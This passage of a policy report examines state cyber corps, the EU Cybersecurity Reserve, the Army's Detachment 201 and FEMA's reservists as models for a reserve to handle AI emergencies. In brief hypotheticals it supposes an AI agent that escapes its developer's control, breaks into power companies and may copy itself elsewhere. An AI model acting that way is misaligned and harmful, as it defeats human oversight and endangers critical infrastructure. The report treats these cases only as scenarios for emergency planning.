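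These checks seem to be a good way to keep a reserve active. There were only six incidents in three years, and most members wouldn't have worked on any given one. An official setting up a similar corps in Oklahoma told Government Technology that routine work such as security assessments keeps volunteers engaged and their skills sharp. Members of an AI reserve could similarly help the government test new models, which would also teach them how particular models behave.

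Ohio also tests its volunteers. The University of Cincinnati's *UC hosts exercise to prepare Ohio for potential cyberattacks* (2023) describes an exercise in which reserve teams from Cincinnati, Columbus and Cleveland fought off a simulated attack. Evaluators judged how effective and nimble the teams were and whether they followed procedures. The exercise is now annual, and the fifth ran for four days in July 2026, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Ohio Cyber Guardian trains cyber professionals at UC’s Digital Futures* (2026). The evaluators' scores don't appear to be public, so it's hard to say whether the teams are improving.

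### The first deployment, February 2021

Ohio first used the reserve 16 months after the law passed, when hackers broke into a government agency's network and demanded a ransom. The state has never named the agency, but the outline of the response is public.

1. **Request.** Local governments in Ohio ask for help with a cyberattack in the same way as for a flood, by calling the county's emergency management agency. The Sentinel-Tribune, a local newspaper, described this incident as an attack on state government, so the victim may have gone directly to state officials.
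2. **Decision.** Officials assess each request before the governor sends anyone. The magazine article *OhCR* explains that the governor can send the National Guard's cyber teams and, in more complex cases, the reserve as well. DeWine did both.
3. **Call-up.** The governor put one reservist on state active duty, according to Beougher (2021), in *Ohio Cyber Reserve member deployed in cybersecurity response*.
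4. **Work.** The reservist joined National Guard and state government staff who were trying to contain the breach and deal with the ransom demand.
5. **Departure.** A spokesperson for the adjutant general said that the team's quick response had helped the agency secure its network and return to normal. After an attack, the reserve usually analyses what went wrong and helps the victim to fix it.

The public accounts don't give the length of the response. The Sentinel-Tribune dates the deployment to 17 February, but the National Guard's article, published the next day, describes the response in the past tense. 17 February is probably the date the state announced the deployment rather than the date it began, though the reservist may have finished in about a day.

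The case shows that Ohio's procedure can work for one person. Within the programme's first year and a half, the state found a suitable civilian, put them on the payroll and integrated them into a military-led team. The case provides much less evidence about surge capacity, because one reservist can't have added much to the number of people working on the problem. That person may have had a skill that the National Guard lacked, but the state hasn't said so.

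### Response and recovery

Ohio's reserve faced harder cases in 2024, when hackers attacked the state's largest cities. In June a ransomware attack closed Cleveland's City Hall, and the city asked the reserve for help. The next month, hackers stole the personal information of thousands of people from Columbus, which had to disconnect from the internet. The reserve also helped Columbus respond and recommended ways to prevent future attacks.

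Razeeq contrasts these cities with Clay County, Indiana, which suffered an attack around the same time. Indiana had no volunteer corps, and most of the county's functions were still offline nearly a month later. Razeeq argues that a corps would have given the county more resources for recovery.

That is plausible, but Columbus makes the comparison much less convincing. Officials there noticed the attack on 18 July 2024 and shut down the city's systems to stop it. The systems were down for months, and some weren't fully working until 2025 (Shillcock, 2026, *Columbus' IT director retiring nearly two years after major cyber attack*). So the city with a reserve may have taken longer to recover than the county without one. But Columbus is far bigger and has more complicated systems, so we can't tell from these cases how much the reserve helped.

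A better explanation may be that reserves help with only part of the response to an attack. Bell describes recovery as the longest and most expensive phase, and says it usually involves outside companies and insurers. Volunteers can help a city find the intruders and decide what to disconnect, but they can't spend six months rebuilding its computer systems.

An AI emergency could have a similar split. Reservists might need a week to establish that a model was unsafe, while hospitals and banks that relied on it might need months to replace it. The permanent staff to manage that replacement would have to come from outside the reserve.

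### What state laws have to settle

By 2024 Maryland, Michigan, Ohio, Texas and Wisconsin had state-run cyber corps, and New Jersey launched one with unpaid volunteers in December 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Virginia's governor vetoed a proposal to study the idea, partly because of unresolved legal issues, and Oklahoma slowed its plans so that it could examine them.

New America's *Civilian Cyber Corps* (2024) is a think tank's attempt to save states some of this work by offering a model law. Razeeq, who was a fellow at New America, made the case for one in September 2024 after finding that existing state laws deal with broadly the same issues. The most important are:

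| Provision | Problem it addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | A volunteer accidentally deletes a client's data | Michigan protects volunteers from negligence claims over their work for the corps |
| Background checks | Volunteers see sensitive networks | Michigan and Ohio both screen volunteers |
| Confidentiality | Volunteers learn a client's weaknesses | Michigan's volunteers sign a confidentiality agreement |
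| Employment status | Volunteers may need pay and legal standing | Ohio makes them state employees during a call-up |
| Activation | The corps sits idle because the threshold is too high | Michigan's technology department can send volunteers without an emergency declaration |
| Eligible clients | A corps may compete with private firms, or leave a private water company without help | Michigan can help businesses as well as public bodies |

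Michigan recruited volunteers for about four years before it passed a law to protect them from being sued. Without that protection, many people would be reluctant to work on a hospital's network, even if they were confident in their skills.

However, immunity means that an organisation may have nobody to sue if a volunteer makes its problems worse. This seems fair for a small town getting free help. It would be harder to accept in an AI emergency if a reservist wrongly advised the government to shut down a model that thousands of businesses relied on. An AI reserve would need to decide in advance whether the government would pay for such mistakes.

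The National Governors Association warned that companies might not let a volunteer who worked for a competitor onto their network, even with a signed confidentiality agreement. AI companies would probably be even more reluctant.

Volunteers might also damage evidence the police need. This hasn't happened in Michigan, but the corps has no close connection to the police or the National Guard, so its leaders have been writing standard procedures to prevent it. These procedures sometimes stop the corps from joining a response where it could help.

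Wisconsin is the exception because it has never passed a law to govern its corps, yet it uses the corps for incident response more often than other states do. Razeeq attributes this to the lack of legal restrictions to slow it down. That is probably part of the reason, but the corps had also received nearly $600,000 a year in federal grants, and state officials toured Wisconsin to tell local governments about it. It was also much bigger than Michigan's, with 216 volunteers in 2022 and 350 by the time Government Technology spoke to Wisconsin's head of security.

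Only 62 of the Wisconsin corps's 216 members were qualified incident responders. Most of the others were still gaining experience or helped in other ways. Wisconsin deserves some credit for publishing both numbers, because the membership figure alone would have made the corps's capacity to respond to an attack look more than three times as large as it was.

### Estonia's Cyber Defence League

Estonia set up its Cyber Defence League in 2008, after a three-week cyberattack that the National Governors Association attributes to Russia. Most of its volunteers are security professionals from private companies. Their unit is part of a national defence organisation, so they train regularly with the bodies they would help in a crisis.

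Michigan built its reserve differently from Estonia. It began by finding skilled individuals and was still working on its procedures nine years later. Estonia's volunteers belong to an institution, which should save time when an attack begins because they have already worked with the officials. Ohio has moved some way towards Estonia's approach by basing its teams with the National Guard.

Estonia's model would be difficult to copy completely. The country has only about 1.3 million people, so volunteers and officials can get to know each other more easily, and a hostile neighbour gives volunteers an obvious reason to join. An American AI reserve would probably recruit many of its members in California to help agencies in Washington. Members and agency officials would need to meet several times a year to build similar relationships, and people at AI companies may not have the time.

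Regular training does not settle the legal questions either. A student team advising New York City's cyber command studied Estonia and Michigan as possible models (Columbia SIPA, 2020). One of its main unanswered questions was who would be liable if no law specifically protected cyber volunteers.

### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is made up of private security companies rather than individual members. Under the Cyber Solidarity Act, which came into force in February 2025, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, buys a certain amount of help from these companies in advance. If there is a major attack, the companies must send responders, and they choose which of their employees go.

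According to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2026), a member state's cyber crisis authority or national response team requests the reserve's help through ENISA, which assesses the request. EU institutions go through their own response team, CERT-EU. Member states also nominate a contact person in advance. The reserve's responders can help governments and organisations in critical sectors such as health and energy.

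The EU reserve's budget is €36 million over three years, or €12 million a year. ENISA hasn't published a price list, but at €2,000 a day per expert, this would buy 6,000 days of work a year. That is about 23 experts working full time, or 222 days for each of the 27 member states. It would be plenty for a few serious attacks, but would run short if ten countries needed help at once.

One of the best features of the EU's reserve is that contracts can let ENISA convert unused response days into preparedness work, such as helping an organisation prevent attacks. The EU therefore gets something for its money even if nobody activates the reserve, which makes the budget easier to defend. The companies may also get to know some networks before they have to respond to attacks on them.

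ENISA doesn't name the companies in its description of the reserve, but says that all of them passed a check of whether they are controlled by EU governments or citizens, or by those of certain other eligible countries. The check lowers the risk that a foreign government could influence the responders. For an AI reserve, the same check could exclude some of the most useful companies, because most leading AI developers are American or Chinese.

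There is no clear sign that anyone had activated the reserve for a real attack by late 2026. The Cyber Europe 2026 exercise gave it a trial run in June, simulating attacks that stopped cargo and cross-border trains. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* reports that participants had to follow ENISA's procedures for requesting responders, which earlier Cyber Europe exercises had never tested.

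The same month, the EU opened the reserve to Ukraine, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026). The Record's *EU grants Ukraine access to cybersecurity reserve for major attacks* reports that Ukraine can ask for help when an attack is too much for its own teams. Ukraine could well be the first to test the reserve seriously, because it suffers serious cyberattacks so often. Moldova already had access, though the Commission dates this to 2024 and The Record to 2025.

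### A claim on companies instead of people

A government that contracts with companies in advance avoids several of the slowest steps in calling up a reservist. It doesn't have to appoint anyone to a public job, and the company has already agreed to release its staff in return for payment. If one responder is ill or on holiday, the company can send another. Michigan's volunteers can decline any assignment, but a company that did so would risk breaking its contract.

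The United States already has a standby reserve of private aircraft, with airlines contracted to provide planes when the government needs them. AFCEA, an association for defence communications specialists, has noted this precedent in discussing civilian cyber forces. The Atlantic Council's *Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States* (2026) has since proposed a corps of leading private cybersecurity providers to work with the government.

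But double-counting can still happen at the company level. A security firm might promise the same 20 responders to ENISA, three banks and a hospital group. This works as long as only one of them is under attack. In a large attack, all five clients could call on the same day, and the firm would have to choose which to help. ENISA could reduce this risk by requiring each company to keep some staff free of other commitments, but that would cost more because the company would have to pay them even when they weren't needed.

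An AI reserve built this way could also have trouble finding experts without a conflict of interest. Many security companies can investigate a hacked hospital, so ENISA can avoid using one that has such a conflict. If an AI company's newest model were behaving dangerously, that company might be the only one that knew how the model worked. A contract could oblige the company to provide engineers, but the government would still want independent experts to check what those engineers said.

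The two approaches could work together, since contracts seem better for getting many people quickly and individual reservists for independent advice.

| | Michigan | Ohio | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 2017 state law, four years after launch | 2019 state law | Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025 |
| Who responds | Just over 60 volunteers in 2022 | Over 100 volunteers in 2023 | Private companies' staff |
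| Who decides | State technology department | Governor | ENISA assesses requests |
| Pay during a response | None | State pay | Under the company's contract |
| Known use | "A handful" of incidents by 2022 | Six incidents in the first three years | Tested in a June 2026 exercise |
| Budget | Half spent on training in 2017 | $550,000 in fiscal year 2021 | €36 million over three years |

None of the three seems to publish response times. Ohio's programme administrator describes its help as immediate, which is encouraging but isn't a measurement. Even a record of when each request arrived and when the first responder started work would help anyone designing another reserve.

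### Would this work for AI?

The state corps show that a government can keep a few dozen specialists on call for a modest budget and use them in real incidents. This works partly because cyberattacks are common and often similar. Ransomware alone hit 2,207 American hospitals, schools and government bodies in 2023, according to an estimate by the security company Emsisoft that Razeeq cites. A volunteer whose job is protecting a bank from ransomware can use much the same methods to help a school.

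Cybersecurity specialists have also agreed on what a competent person should know. Michigan can rely on standard certificates and a few ten-minute tests, and Ohio's teams check networks against a widely used federal framework. There is no equivalent test for handling an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control. Very few people have dealt with such an incident, and those who have probably learned methods specific to one company's models. Until specialists agree on shared methods, managers of an AI reserve will have to rely heavily on reputation and personal recommendations.

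Cyber reserves also have far more people to recruit from than an AI reserve would. The National Governors Association reported that the global cybersecurity workforce grew by 700,000 in a single year. Even so, recruitment has been slow. In 2018 New America proposed a national corps with an average of 500 members per state. SecurityWeek called this somewhat ambitious, because Michigan had reached only about 100 after five years.

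State corps also get access more easily. Their volunteers need a background check but usually not a federal security clearance, and the victim invites them in because it wants its computers working again. An AI company might have good reasons to keep outsiders away from its model, especially if regulators could later use what they found. Federal reservists who were ready within hours could then wait a week for permission to examine the model.

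## Technology specialists in the military reserve

The US military reserve already has much of what a new civilian reserve would have to create, including a pay system, legal authority to order members to work, and job protection under USERRA. Since 2025 the Army has used the reserve to recruit senior people from technology companies, who become officers but keep their regular jobs.

### Detachment 201

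The U.S. Army created a reserve unit called Detachment 201 in June 2025, with four members. *Army Launches Detachment 201* (U.S. Army, 2025) describes them as part-time senior advisers who would work on targeted projects. Three more joined a year later, according to *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (U.S. Army, 2026). There is no sign that the unit has grown since.

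| Member | Position when commissioned | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | Chief technology officer, Palantir | June 2025 |
| Andrew Bosworth | Chief technology officer, Meta | June 2025 |
| Kevin Weil | Chief product officer, OpenAI | June 2025 |
| Bob McGrew | Adviser, Thinking Machines Lab; formerly chief research officer, OpenAI | June 2025 |
| Dane Knecht | Chief technology officer, Cloudflare | June 2026 |
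| Sam Pullara | Managing director and chief technology officer, Sutter Hill Ventures | June 2026 |
| Serkan Piantino | Co-founder of Facebook AI Research; formerly a vice president at Reddit | June 2026 |

All seven are lieutenant colonels, a rank that takes most officers over a decade to reach (Baker, *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit*, 2026). The Army had practical reasons to start them at that rank. Military.com reported that lieutenant colonel is often the lowest rank that gets someone into meetings at the Pentagon (*Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves*, 2025). Colonel, the next rank up, would have required Senate confirmation.

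The newest members signed eight-year contracts as Individual Mobilization Augmentees, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026). The military assigns these reservists individually to organisations that need them, instead of calling up a whole unit. Members must serve at least 112 hours a year, some of which can be remote. That is 14 eight-hour days, or a little over a third of the 38 days that military reservists usually serve. If all seven members served only the minimum, they would provide 98 days a year, or about 0.4 full-time equivalents.

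The Army says the first four influenced its work on munitions supply chains, factory investments, autonomous systems and defences against drones. Its chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) that the four helped the Army place software developers in operational units and worked on adapting self-driving car technology for robots in the air and at sea. It's hard to judge how much they contributed, because the Army hasn't published their advice or said how many hours they worked.

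None of this was emergency work, and it isn't clear how the Army would use the unit in a crisis. In 2025 the Army said the executives would not deploy to any theatre of war, according to Computer Weekly, but in 2026 Miller called them "deployable assets". In an AI emergency, the executives would probably work at a desk anyway, but they would have to know whether the Army could order them to report for duty.

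Joining is also slow. The Army has cut the time it takes to bring in a directly commissioned officer from more than 18 months to about six. Even then, the three officers who joined in June 2026 couldn't start on any project until the Army had reviewed their financial disclosure forms.

Other services are recruiting too. The Marine Corps activated an innovation unit in 2023, and in June 2026 the Navy began looking for engineers, software architects and other technical leaders. The Navy soon had more than 200 applications for a unit it intends to keep small, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy sees scores of applications for tech-focused Reserve unit, mirroring Army push*. Recruits must hold a Top Secret clearance or be eligible for one, as Task & Purpose's *New officers in Navy tech unit could join* (2026) reports. The Navy wanted to choose its first officers by early October, but it isn't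 clear whether any have started.

The Navy's unit may be more useful in an AI emergency than Detachment 201 because it seeks people who will build things as well as advise. The Army has a similar route for people with three to five years in technology jobs, who join as lieutenants and captains. An investigation into a misbehaving model would need more people like these than chief technology officers.

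### The financial-interest rule

A reservist who advises the government on an AI system may also work for the company that built it, or own its shares. The main federal rule on such conflicts of interest, in the U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, is a criminal law. It applies when all of the following are true:

- The person is an officer or employee of the executive branch. Special government employees count.
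- They take part "personally and substantially" in some government work. Giving advice or a recommendation is enough, even if somebody else makes the decision.
- The work concerns a "particular matter", such as a contract, an investigation or an order to one company. Broad policy usually doesn't count.
- They know that the matter affects their own finances, or those of their spouse, minor child or employer.

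The financial-interest rule applies to Reserve officers even when they serve part-time. The U.S. Code classes them as special government employees, whom the rule covers, while they are on active duty solely for training. Those who volunteer for more than 130 days of active duty are also covered, and become subject to the stricter ethics rules for regular officers. An appeals court applied that limit to a Reserve officer in *U.S. v. Baird, 29 F.3d 647 (D.C. Cir. 1994)*, according to a summary by the Office of Government Ethics (1994).

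People usually comply by recusing themselves, which means staying out of the matter entirely. They can also sell their shares, but this doesn't help if they still work for the company.

The third option is a waiver. The official who appointed the person can decide in writing, after seeing full details of the financial interest, that it is too small to be likely to affect their work. That might suit an academic with a few shares in an AI company, but it would be hard to justify for an engineer with $10 million in stock. Members of formal federal advisory committees can get a waiver under a more generous test, which weighs the government's need for them against the conflict, but reservists who joined an investigation team wouldn't normally qualify.

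### The dispute over Detachment 201

Military.com spoke to nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides soon after the first four executives joined. Most strongly supported bringing technologists into uniform, but nearly all were worried about how the Army had done it.

The executives' companies had a lot of business with the Pentagon. Palantir held a $759 million Army contract for AI development, OpenAI won a $200 million defense contract within days of the ceremony, and Meta had just agreed to pursue military work with the defense company Anduril. Sankar had sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock the year before and would earn about $10,000 a year as a part-time officer, pay that a Palantir spokesperson said would go to charity.

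The Army first answered that the executives wouldn't decide what to buy. Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’* (2025) reports that, according to a spokesman, they would work on broad topics such as recruiting and training technical staff, with firewalls between their two jobs. This answer was weak because advice on a particular matter can also break the law. Someone who recommends that the Army buy more AI software could benefit a company without seeing a contract.

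On 1 July 2025 the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate. According to MeriTalk, it argued that the executives might favour their companies or pass on confidential information. The inspector general does not appear to have announced a decision.

By June 2026 the Army had much better safeguards against conflicts of interest. Members must disclose their finances and take ethics training every year, and lawyers review each task before a member starts it. Members must recuse themselves from anything that affects their financial interests, and they can't take part in choosing suppliers.

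This may be consistent with Military.com's 2025 report that the executives would not recuse themselves from business dealings with the Defense Department, though it looks like a reversal. Sankar could stay out of every Palantir matter as an Army officer and still, as Palantir's chief technology officer, help the company sell to the Army. Recusal also can't stop executives from getting to know generals who may later be their customers.

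The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* argues that the Army still has to prove that the separation works. It reports that Sankar holds Palantir stock and options worth more than $200 million, and that the Pentagon has made Palantir its main AI platform. The Army could help prove this by publishing how often members have recused themselves and from what.

Some critics think recusal isn't enough even when people follow the rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued this about Michael Obadal, an Anduril employee nominated for a senior civilian post in the Army who planned to keep his Anduril shares. Warren wrote that some Army work could affect Anduril without meeting the narrow legal definition of a "particular matter", so Obadal would be free to do it. The same could happen in Detachment 201 if members advised the Army to use more autonomous weapons in general. AI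 companies would benefit, but the advice might be too broad for the law to cover.

### What recusal would cost in an AI emergency

Miller told DefenseScoop that Sankar, the technology chief of one of the Army's main AI suppliers, can't work on AI programmes as a reservist but has been very helpful with managing talent. The restriction seems right, given Sankar's shares, but it also means that the Army can't use his AI expertise on those programmes.

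The Army can tolerate this loss in peacetime, when it can ask someone else or wait, but in an AI emergency there may be nobody else. Suppose an AI agent has broken into several power companies, and the government is deciding whether to order the agent's developer to shut down every copy. The engineers who trained the agent are the most likely to know how it would react and whether it could have copied itself elsewhere. But the order would cost their employer a lot of money, so a reservist from that company couldn't legally advise on it without a waiver.

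Reservists from rival companies might also have to stay out, since a shutdown would send their employers new customers. In a reserve of 100 members, 20 from each of five leading AI companies, excluding only the developer's staff would leave 80 people, but nobody would be left if lawyers decided that every rival stood to gain. Lawyers might not go that far, because the effect on a rival has to be direct and predictable to disqualify its staff. But they would have to decide at the start of the emergency, when the facts were least clear.

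Former employees aren't always an easy solution. They may know an AI company's systems nearly as well as current staff, but many will still own shares in it.

The rule restricts what people do as government officials, so the company's engineers can still answer investigators' questions on behalf of their employer. Academics, staff of independent testing organisations and former employees who have sold their shares would be well suited to checking those answers. It would make sense to recruit more of them than the military has so far.

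A reserve can also do much of the legal work before an emergency. The FORCE Act's sponsors want conflict-of-interest controls in place before an activation. For AI, a reserve could keep a table of which members could work on an incident at each major company. Members would have to update their disclosures whenever they changed jobs or received new shares. Lawyers would still need to review the particular task, but that might take an hour instead of several weeks.

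### The cyber skills reservists already had in 2015

The military may not need to recruit every specialist from outside, because some of its reservists already do technical work in their civilian jobs. In *Cyber Power Potential of the Army's Reserve Component*, Porche, O'Connell and colleagues (2017) used data from 2015 to try to count the reservists with cyber skills in the Army Reserve and the Army National Guard. They worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does many studies for the military.

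They looked for three signs of cyber skill: a cyber-related military specialty, membership in a cyber-related unit, and a civilian job in computing. They counted one sign as partial expertise, two as mid-level, and all three as deep.

| Expertise | Army National Guard | Army Reserve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 12,081 | 10,205 | 22,286 |
| Mid-level | 2,369 | 1,646 | 4,015 |
| Deep | 242 | 100 | 342 |
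| Any | 14,692 | 11,951 | 26,643 |

Only about 1.3% of the people with some cyber skill had all three signs of it. Another 3,869 worked in computing as civilians but had no cyber role in the military, and the Army wasn't using their skills.

The main problem with these numbers is missing data. Reservists are supposed to report their civilian jobs every year, but only 55% of the Guard and 15% of the Army Reserve had done so. If those who didn't report had similar jobs to those who did, about 440 people in the Guard and 670 in the Army Reserve would have deep expertise, or about 1,100 in total. The same adjustment gives about 11,000 people whose computing skills the Army wasn't using, which matches RAND's estimate. But reservists with computing jobs may have been more or less likely to report than the rest, which would make the adjustment wrong.

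Other errors inflate the total. The cyber-related units included people who worked in supply, public affairs or human resources, and Porche and colleagues counted them because they had no precise definition of a cyber specialty. They also counted civilian web developers and helpdesk staff. The self-reported job data may have an error rate of around 25%. The figure of nearly 27,000 is therefore a poor guide to how many people could have investigated a serious attack.

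The study contains very little about AI. Its list of civilian jobs has no separate category for machine learning, and the data predate ChatGPT by seven years. Some reservists today presumably build or test AI models for a living, but nobody seems to have published a count. Repeating the survey with a few questions about AI would be a cheap first step towards a reserve.

### Finding reservists and calling them up

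The Defense Department has since built an app, GigEagle, to find such people. A project manager says in Vergun's *AI-Powered App Aims to Discover Talent in Guard, Reserve* that the department often had no way to know that a reservist worked in software engineering or cybersecurity. Reservists enter their skills in the app, and a manager who needs help for anything from four hours to several months gets a ranked list of candidates. Reservists can also search for projects themselves.

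The founder of GigEagle, Brigadier General Michael McGinley, once used the app to look for a software developer. It found 197 candidates in seconds, a search that used to take weeks or months, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD’s GigEagle Uses AI to Solve Tech Talent Challenges*. The app had only about 600 users then, so if the search covered only them, nearly a third matched. That suggests either that the early users were very technical or that the search was fairly loose.

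GigEagle has grown quickly. The department launched it more widely in April 2024, and it had more than 4,500 users when it received over $5 million in new funding, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *GigEagle and the DoD's Agile Talent Ecosystem Receives Scaling Investment*. By 2025 it had passed 10,000 users and moved from a prototype to a production contract, according to DefenseScoop's *What’s next for the Pentagon’s AI-enabled GigEagle talent matching tool* (2025). In an AI emergency, it could save officials a lot of time finding reservists who know about machine learning. But it is voluntary, so it misses anyone who hasn't signed up, and those who have may not be available.

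Commanders also need a post for the person, money to pay them and legal authority to call them up. Dalzell, Ginsberg and colleagues (2025), in *An Operational Reserve for New Domains*, examined this problem for US Space Command, which runs military operations in space. They interviewed officials there, at other commands and in the Pentagon, and found that the system for approving reserve posts mostly assumes a traditional war. A command that needs a rare skill for some other mission has trouble getting reservists with that skill.

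Dalzell and colleagues propose a redesigned pool of individual reservists to reinforce a command's permanent staff. Commands could justify posts for any lasting mission their superiors had given them, even in peacetime. They could also create posts specifically for skills that are rare or hard to maintain, when a part-timer would be more efficient than a full-time employee. The proposal would also give commands clearer and broader powers to activate these reservists, and enough money to use them.

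The design was for space, but most of it would suit AI equally well. US Cyber Command, for example, could create ten posts for people who know how AI agents attack networks, recruit from civilian companies to fill them, and train the recruits together a few times a year. Under the current system, it might have to justify the posts by identifying a war plan that requires them.

### Counting the same person twice

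A military reservist with useful civilian skills also has a civilian employer who uses them, and both the employer and the military may need the reservist in the same emergency. For example, if thieves broke into an AI company's network to copy its newest model, the Army could call up its cyber specialists the next day to help with the response, including the reservist who runs the company's security.

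A reservist who works in cybersecurity may be listed as an investigator in the government's emergency plan and as the leader of the defence in their employer's plan, but they can't do both jobs at once. If the Army calls them up during an attack on the company, the company loses the person who knows its network best when it needs them most. Under the Uniformed Services Employment and Reemployment Rights Act (USERRA), it can't refuse to release them for service.

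The conflict-of-interest rule makes the call-up even less useful. Because the reservist's employer has an obvious financial interest in the investigation, Army lawyers would probably keep the reservist out of it. The reservist might then spend the week on an unrelated task while a deputy ran the company's response. In that case, the call-up would weaken the country's overall response even though it gave the Army one more person.

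Calling up the head of security at a different AI company would avoid the conflict over the victim but might not avoid the double-counting, because after a theft like this, every other AI company would want its own security team to check whether the same thieves had got in.

Detachment 201 has the same problem on a small scale. Cloudflare's services sit between many websites and their visitors, so a large attack on American websites could keep Knecht, the company's chief technology officer, very busy in the same week that the Army might well want his advice.

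The military has long had a partial solution. The Congressional Research Service's *Reserve Component Personnel Issues* (2018) explains that reservists with key defense-related civilian jobs go into a category called the Standby Reserve. Despite its name, the Standby Reserve is almost the opposite of an on-call list of experts, because its members don't have to train and the military can order them to duty only in a full mobilisation, such as for a major war.

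Moving AI companies' security chiefs into this category would stop the Army from counting on them, but the Army would lose their help in emergencies that didn't affect their employers. It might be better to ask each company in advance how many of its reservists it would need in an AI emergency. If a company employed ten reservists and would need seven, planners would count on the other three.

The Defense Department set up its database of reservists' civilian jobs partly to show whether a call-up would take too many people from one small company or from a town's emergency services. The database could do the same for AI companies, but only if more reservists report their employers than in 2015, when 85% of the Army Reserve had not reported theirs.

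## FEMA's on-call disaster workers

The state cyber corps have at most a few hundred volunteers each, while FEMA had 6,674 reservists in April 2026, according to GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026). FEMA has needed its reservists for one major disaster after another since 2017, and its experience is probably the best evidence on what happens when a government repeatedly calls on a large civilian reserve. GAO's repeated audits of FEMA's disaster workforce show a wide gap between how many people are on the roster and how many are qualified and at work.

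### How FEMA hires, trains and deploys reservists

FEMA can hire reservists without the open competition that most federal jobs require. GAO reported in May 2023 that FEMA can advertise the posts or take names from current staff, who may suggest friends and relatives. FEMA still interviews these candidates and checks their references. Appointments last up to two years and are renewable. FEMA has offered signing bonuses of $500 to $1,500, according to its *Reservists (On-Call)*.

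FEMA pays reservists only while they are deployed and doesn't guarantee them any work. A deployment can last weeks or months, often in rough conditions, according to FEMA's vacancy notice *Emergency Management Specialist (Disability Integration Advisor)*.

Each reservist belongs to one of 23 cadres, which are groups that do one kind of work, such as logistics. GAO's *FEMA Disaster Workforce* (2020) explains how they train and deploy:

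- New members get a "task book" that lists the courses and practical tasks for their job. A trained colleague, called a coach-and-evaluator, signs off each task, and managers then decide whether to label the person "qualified". This should generally take no more than four years.
- When managers at a disaster ask for a particular job title, software offers the work to people with that title in rotation, based partly on how long ago they last deployed. If someone declines, it asks the next person.
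- Reservists must be ready to leave at 24 hours' notice. FEMA can dismiss anyone who declines three times in a year without a good reason.

Much of the training happens during deployments, so it depends on having a coach there. But in 2017 and 2018, 36% of staff had no coach assigned when their deployments began. RAND's *Mentorship Efforts Within the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Incident Workforce* describes concern within FEMA that reservists arguably needed mentoring most but had the fewest chances to get it.

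### The Surge Capacity Force

When a disaster is too big for FEMA's own workforce, the Secretary of Homeland Security can activate the Surge Capacity Force. Its members are federal employees who volunteer to leave their usual work to help FEMA, normally for up to 45 days. Congress created the force in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina. At first all the volunteers came from the Department of Homeland Security, but in 2017 the department opened the force to staff from other agencies.

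| Year | Surge Capacity Force volunteers |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 4,063 |
| 2024 | About 1,290, for Hurricanes Helene and Milton |
| 2025 | 600 expected to be available |
| 2026 | About 240 expected to be available |

The force has a big advantage over a reserve of outsiders because its members already have government jobs. But each volunteer FEMA gains leaves another agency short a worker. When the administration cut staff across the government in 2025, it shrank both FEMA and its source of extra help. A similar force for AI emergencies would also risk counting the same people twice, since the agencies with AI specialists to lend would probably need them too.

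### Strength against target

FEMA used a statistical model and advice from its cadres to estimate how many disaster workers it needed. It had fewer than that every year from 2019 to 2022, according to GAO. The figures include full-time disaster staff as well as reservists.

| Fiscal year | Disaster staff | Target | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12,096 | 16,290 | 26% |
| 2020 | 13,690 | 16,195 | 15% |
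| 2021 | 11,062 | 17,670 | 37% |
| 2022 | 11,401 | 17,670 | 35% |

The shortfall grew in 2021 because FEMA raised its target by nearly 1,500 and had 2,600 fewer people than the year before. In 2022 the cadre that helps survivors apply for aid was at 89% of its target, while those for logistics, rebuilding grants and reducing future risks were between 44% and 60%.

Official counts of FEMA's reservists differ widely. GAO counted 7,869 in October 2021, while the Congressional Budget Office put the number at about 12,400 that same month. The budget office's figure may include other temporary staff, but the office didn't explain it.

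### Who was available, and who agreed to go

FEMA counts people as available if they aren't deployed or in training, have no leave booked in the next 30 days and have no administrative problems. By this measure, the share of its disaster workforce available at the start of June, when hurricane season begins, fell from 34% in 2022 to 24% in 2023, 17% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*.

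The share of workers available was lowest on 1 November 2024, after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, at 4%. In the cadre that helps survivors apply for aid, 9 of 2,585 people were available, and in logistics, 13 of 1,637 were.

Most of the others were already in the field, where FEMA was supporting 127 disasters and emergencies that month. So FEMA was using its reserve for everyday work and had very little surge capacity left. The same could happen to the proposed reserve at CISA, or to an AI reserve if agencies used it to fill vacancies.

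Many of the people listed as available declined to go. In 2017, staff turned down 30% of requests for Hurricane Harvey, 43% for Irma and 48% for Maria, which struck Puerto Rico less than a month after Harvey reached Texas. FEMA officials blamed fatigue and the harsh conditions on the island. Reservists also risked losing their regular jobs, because no law protected those jobs at the time. The refusal rate fell to 18% for the California wildfires that December, but was between 38% and 42% for the three biggest disasters of 2018.

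### Qualified for the job

GAO found that in October 2017, at the peak of deployments, 54% of staff were doing jobs for which they weren't labeled "qualified". In Puerto Rico, FEMA also had too few bilingual staff, and some of the people it sent couldn't physically handle the conditions, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Report Says Lack of Staff, Resources, Planning Hurt FEMA’s 2017 Disaster* (2018). The unqualified share later fell to 38%, according to Reason's *38 Percent of FEMA Employees Aren't 'Qualified' for Their Jobs*, which cites Politico.

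FEMA's "qualified" label is unreliable. GAO held 14 focus groups with disaster staff who used the qualification system, and people in all 14 said that some "qualified" colleagues couldn't do their jobs. Managers in one field office had 20 such people who lacked basic skills, such as knowing how to access their own programme's computer system. Participants in ten of the groups also knew colleagues who could do the work but weren't officially qualified.

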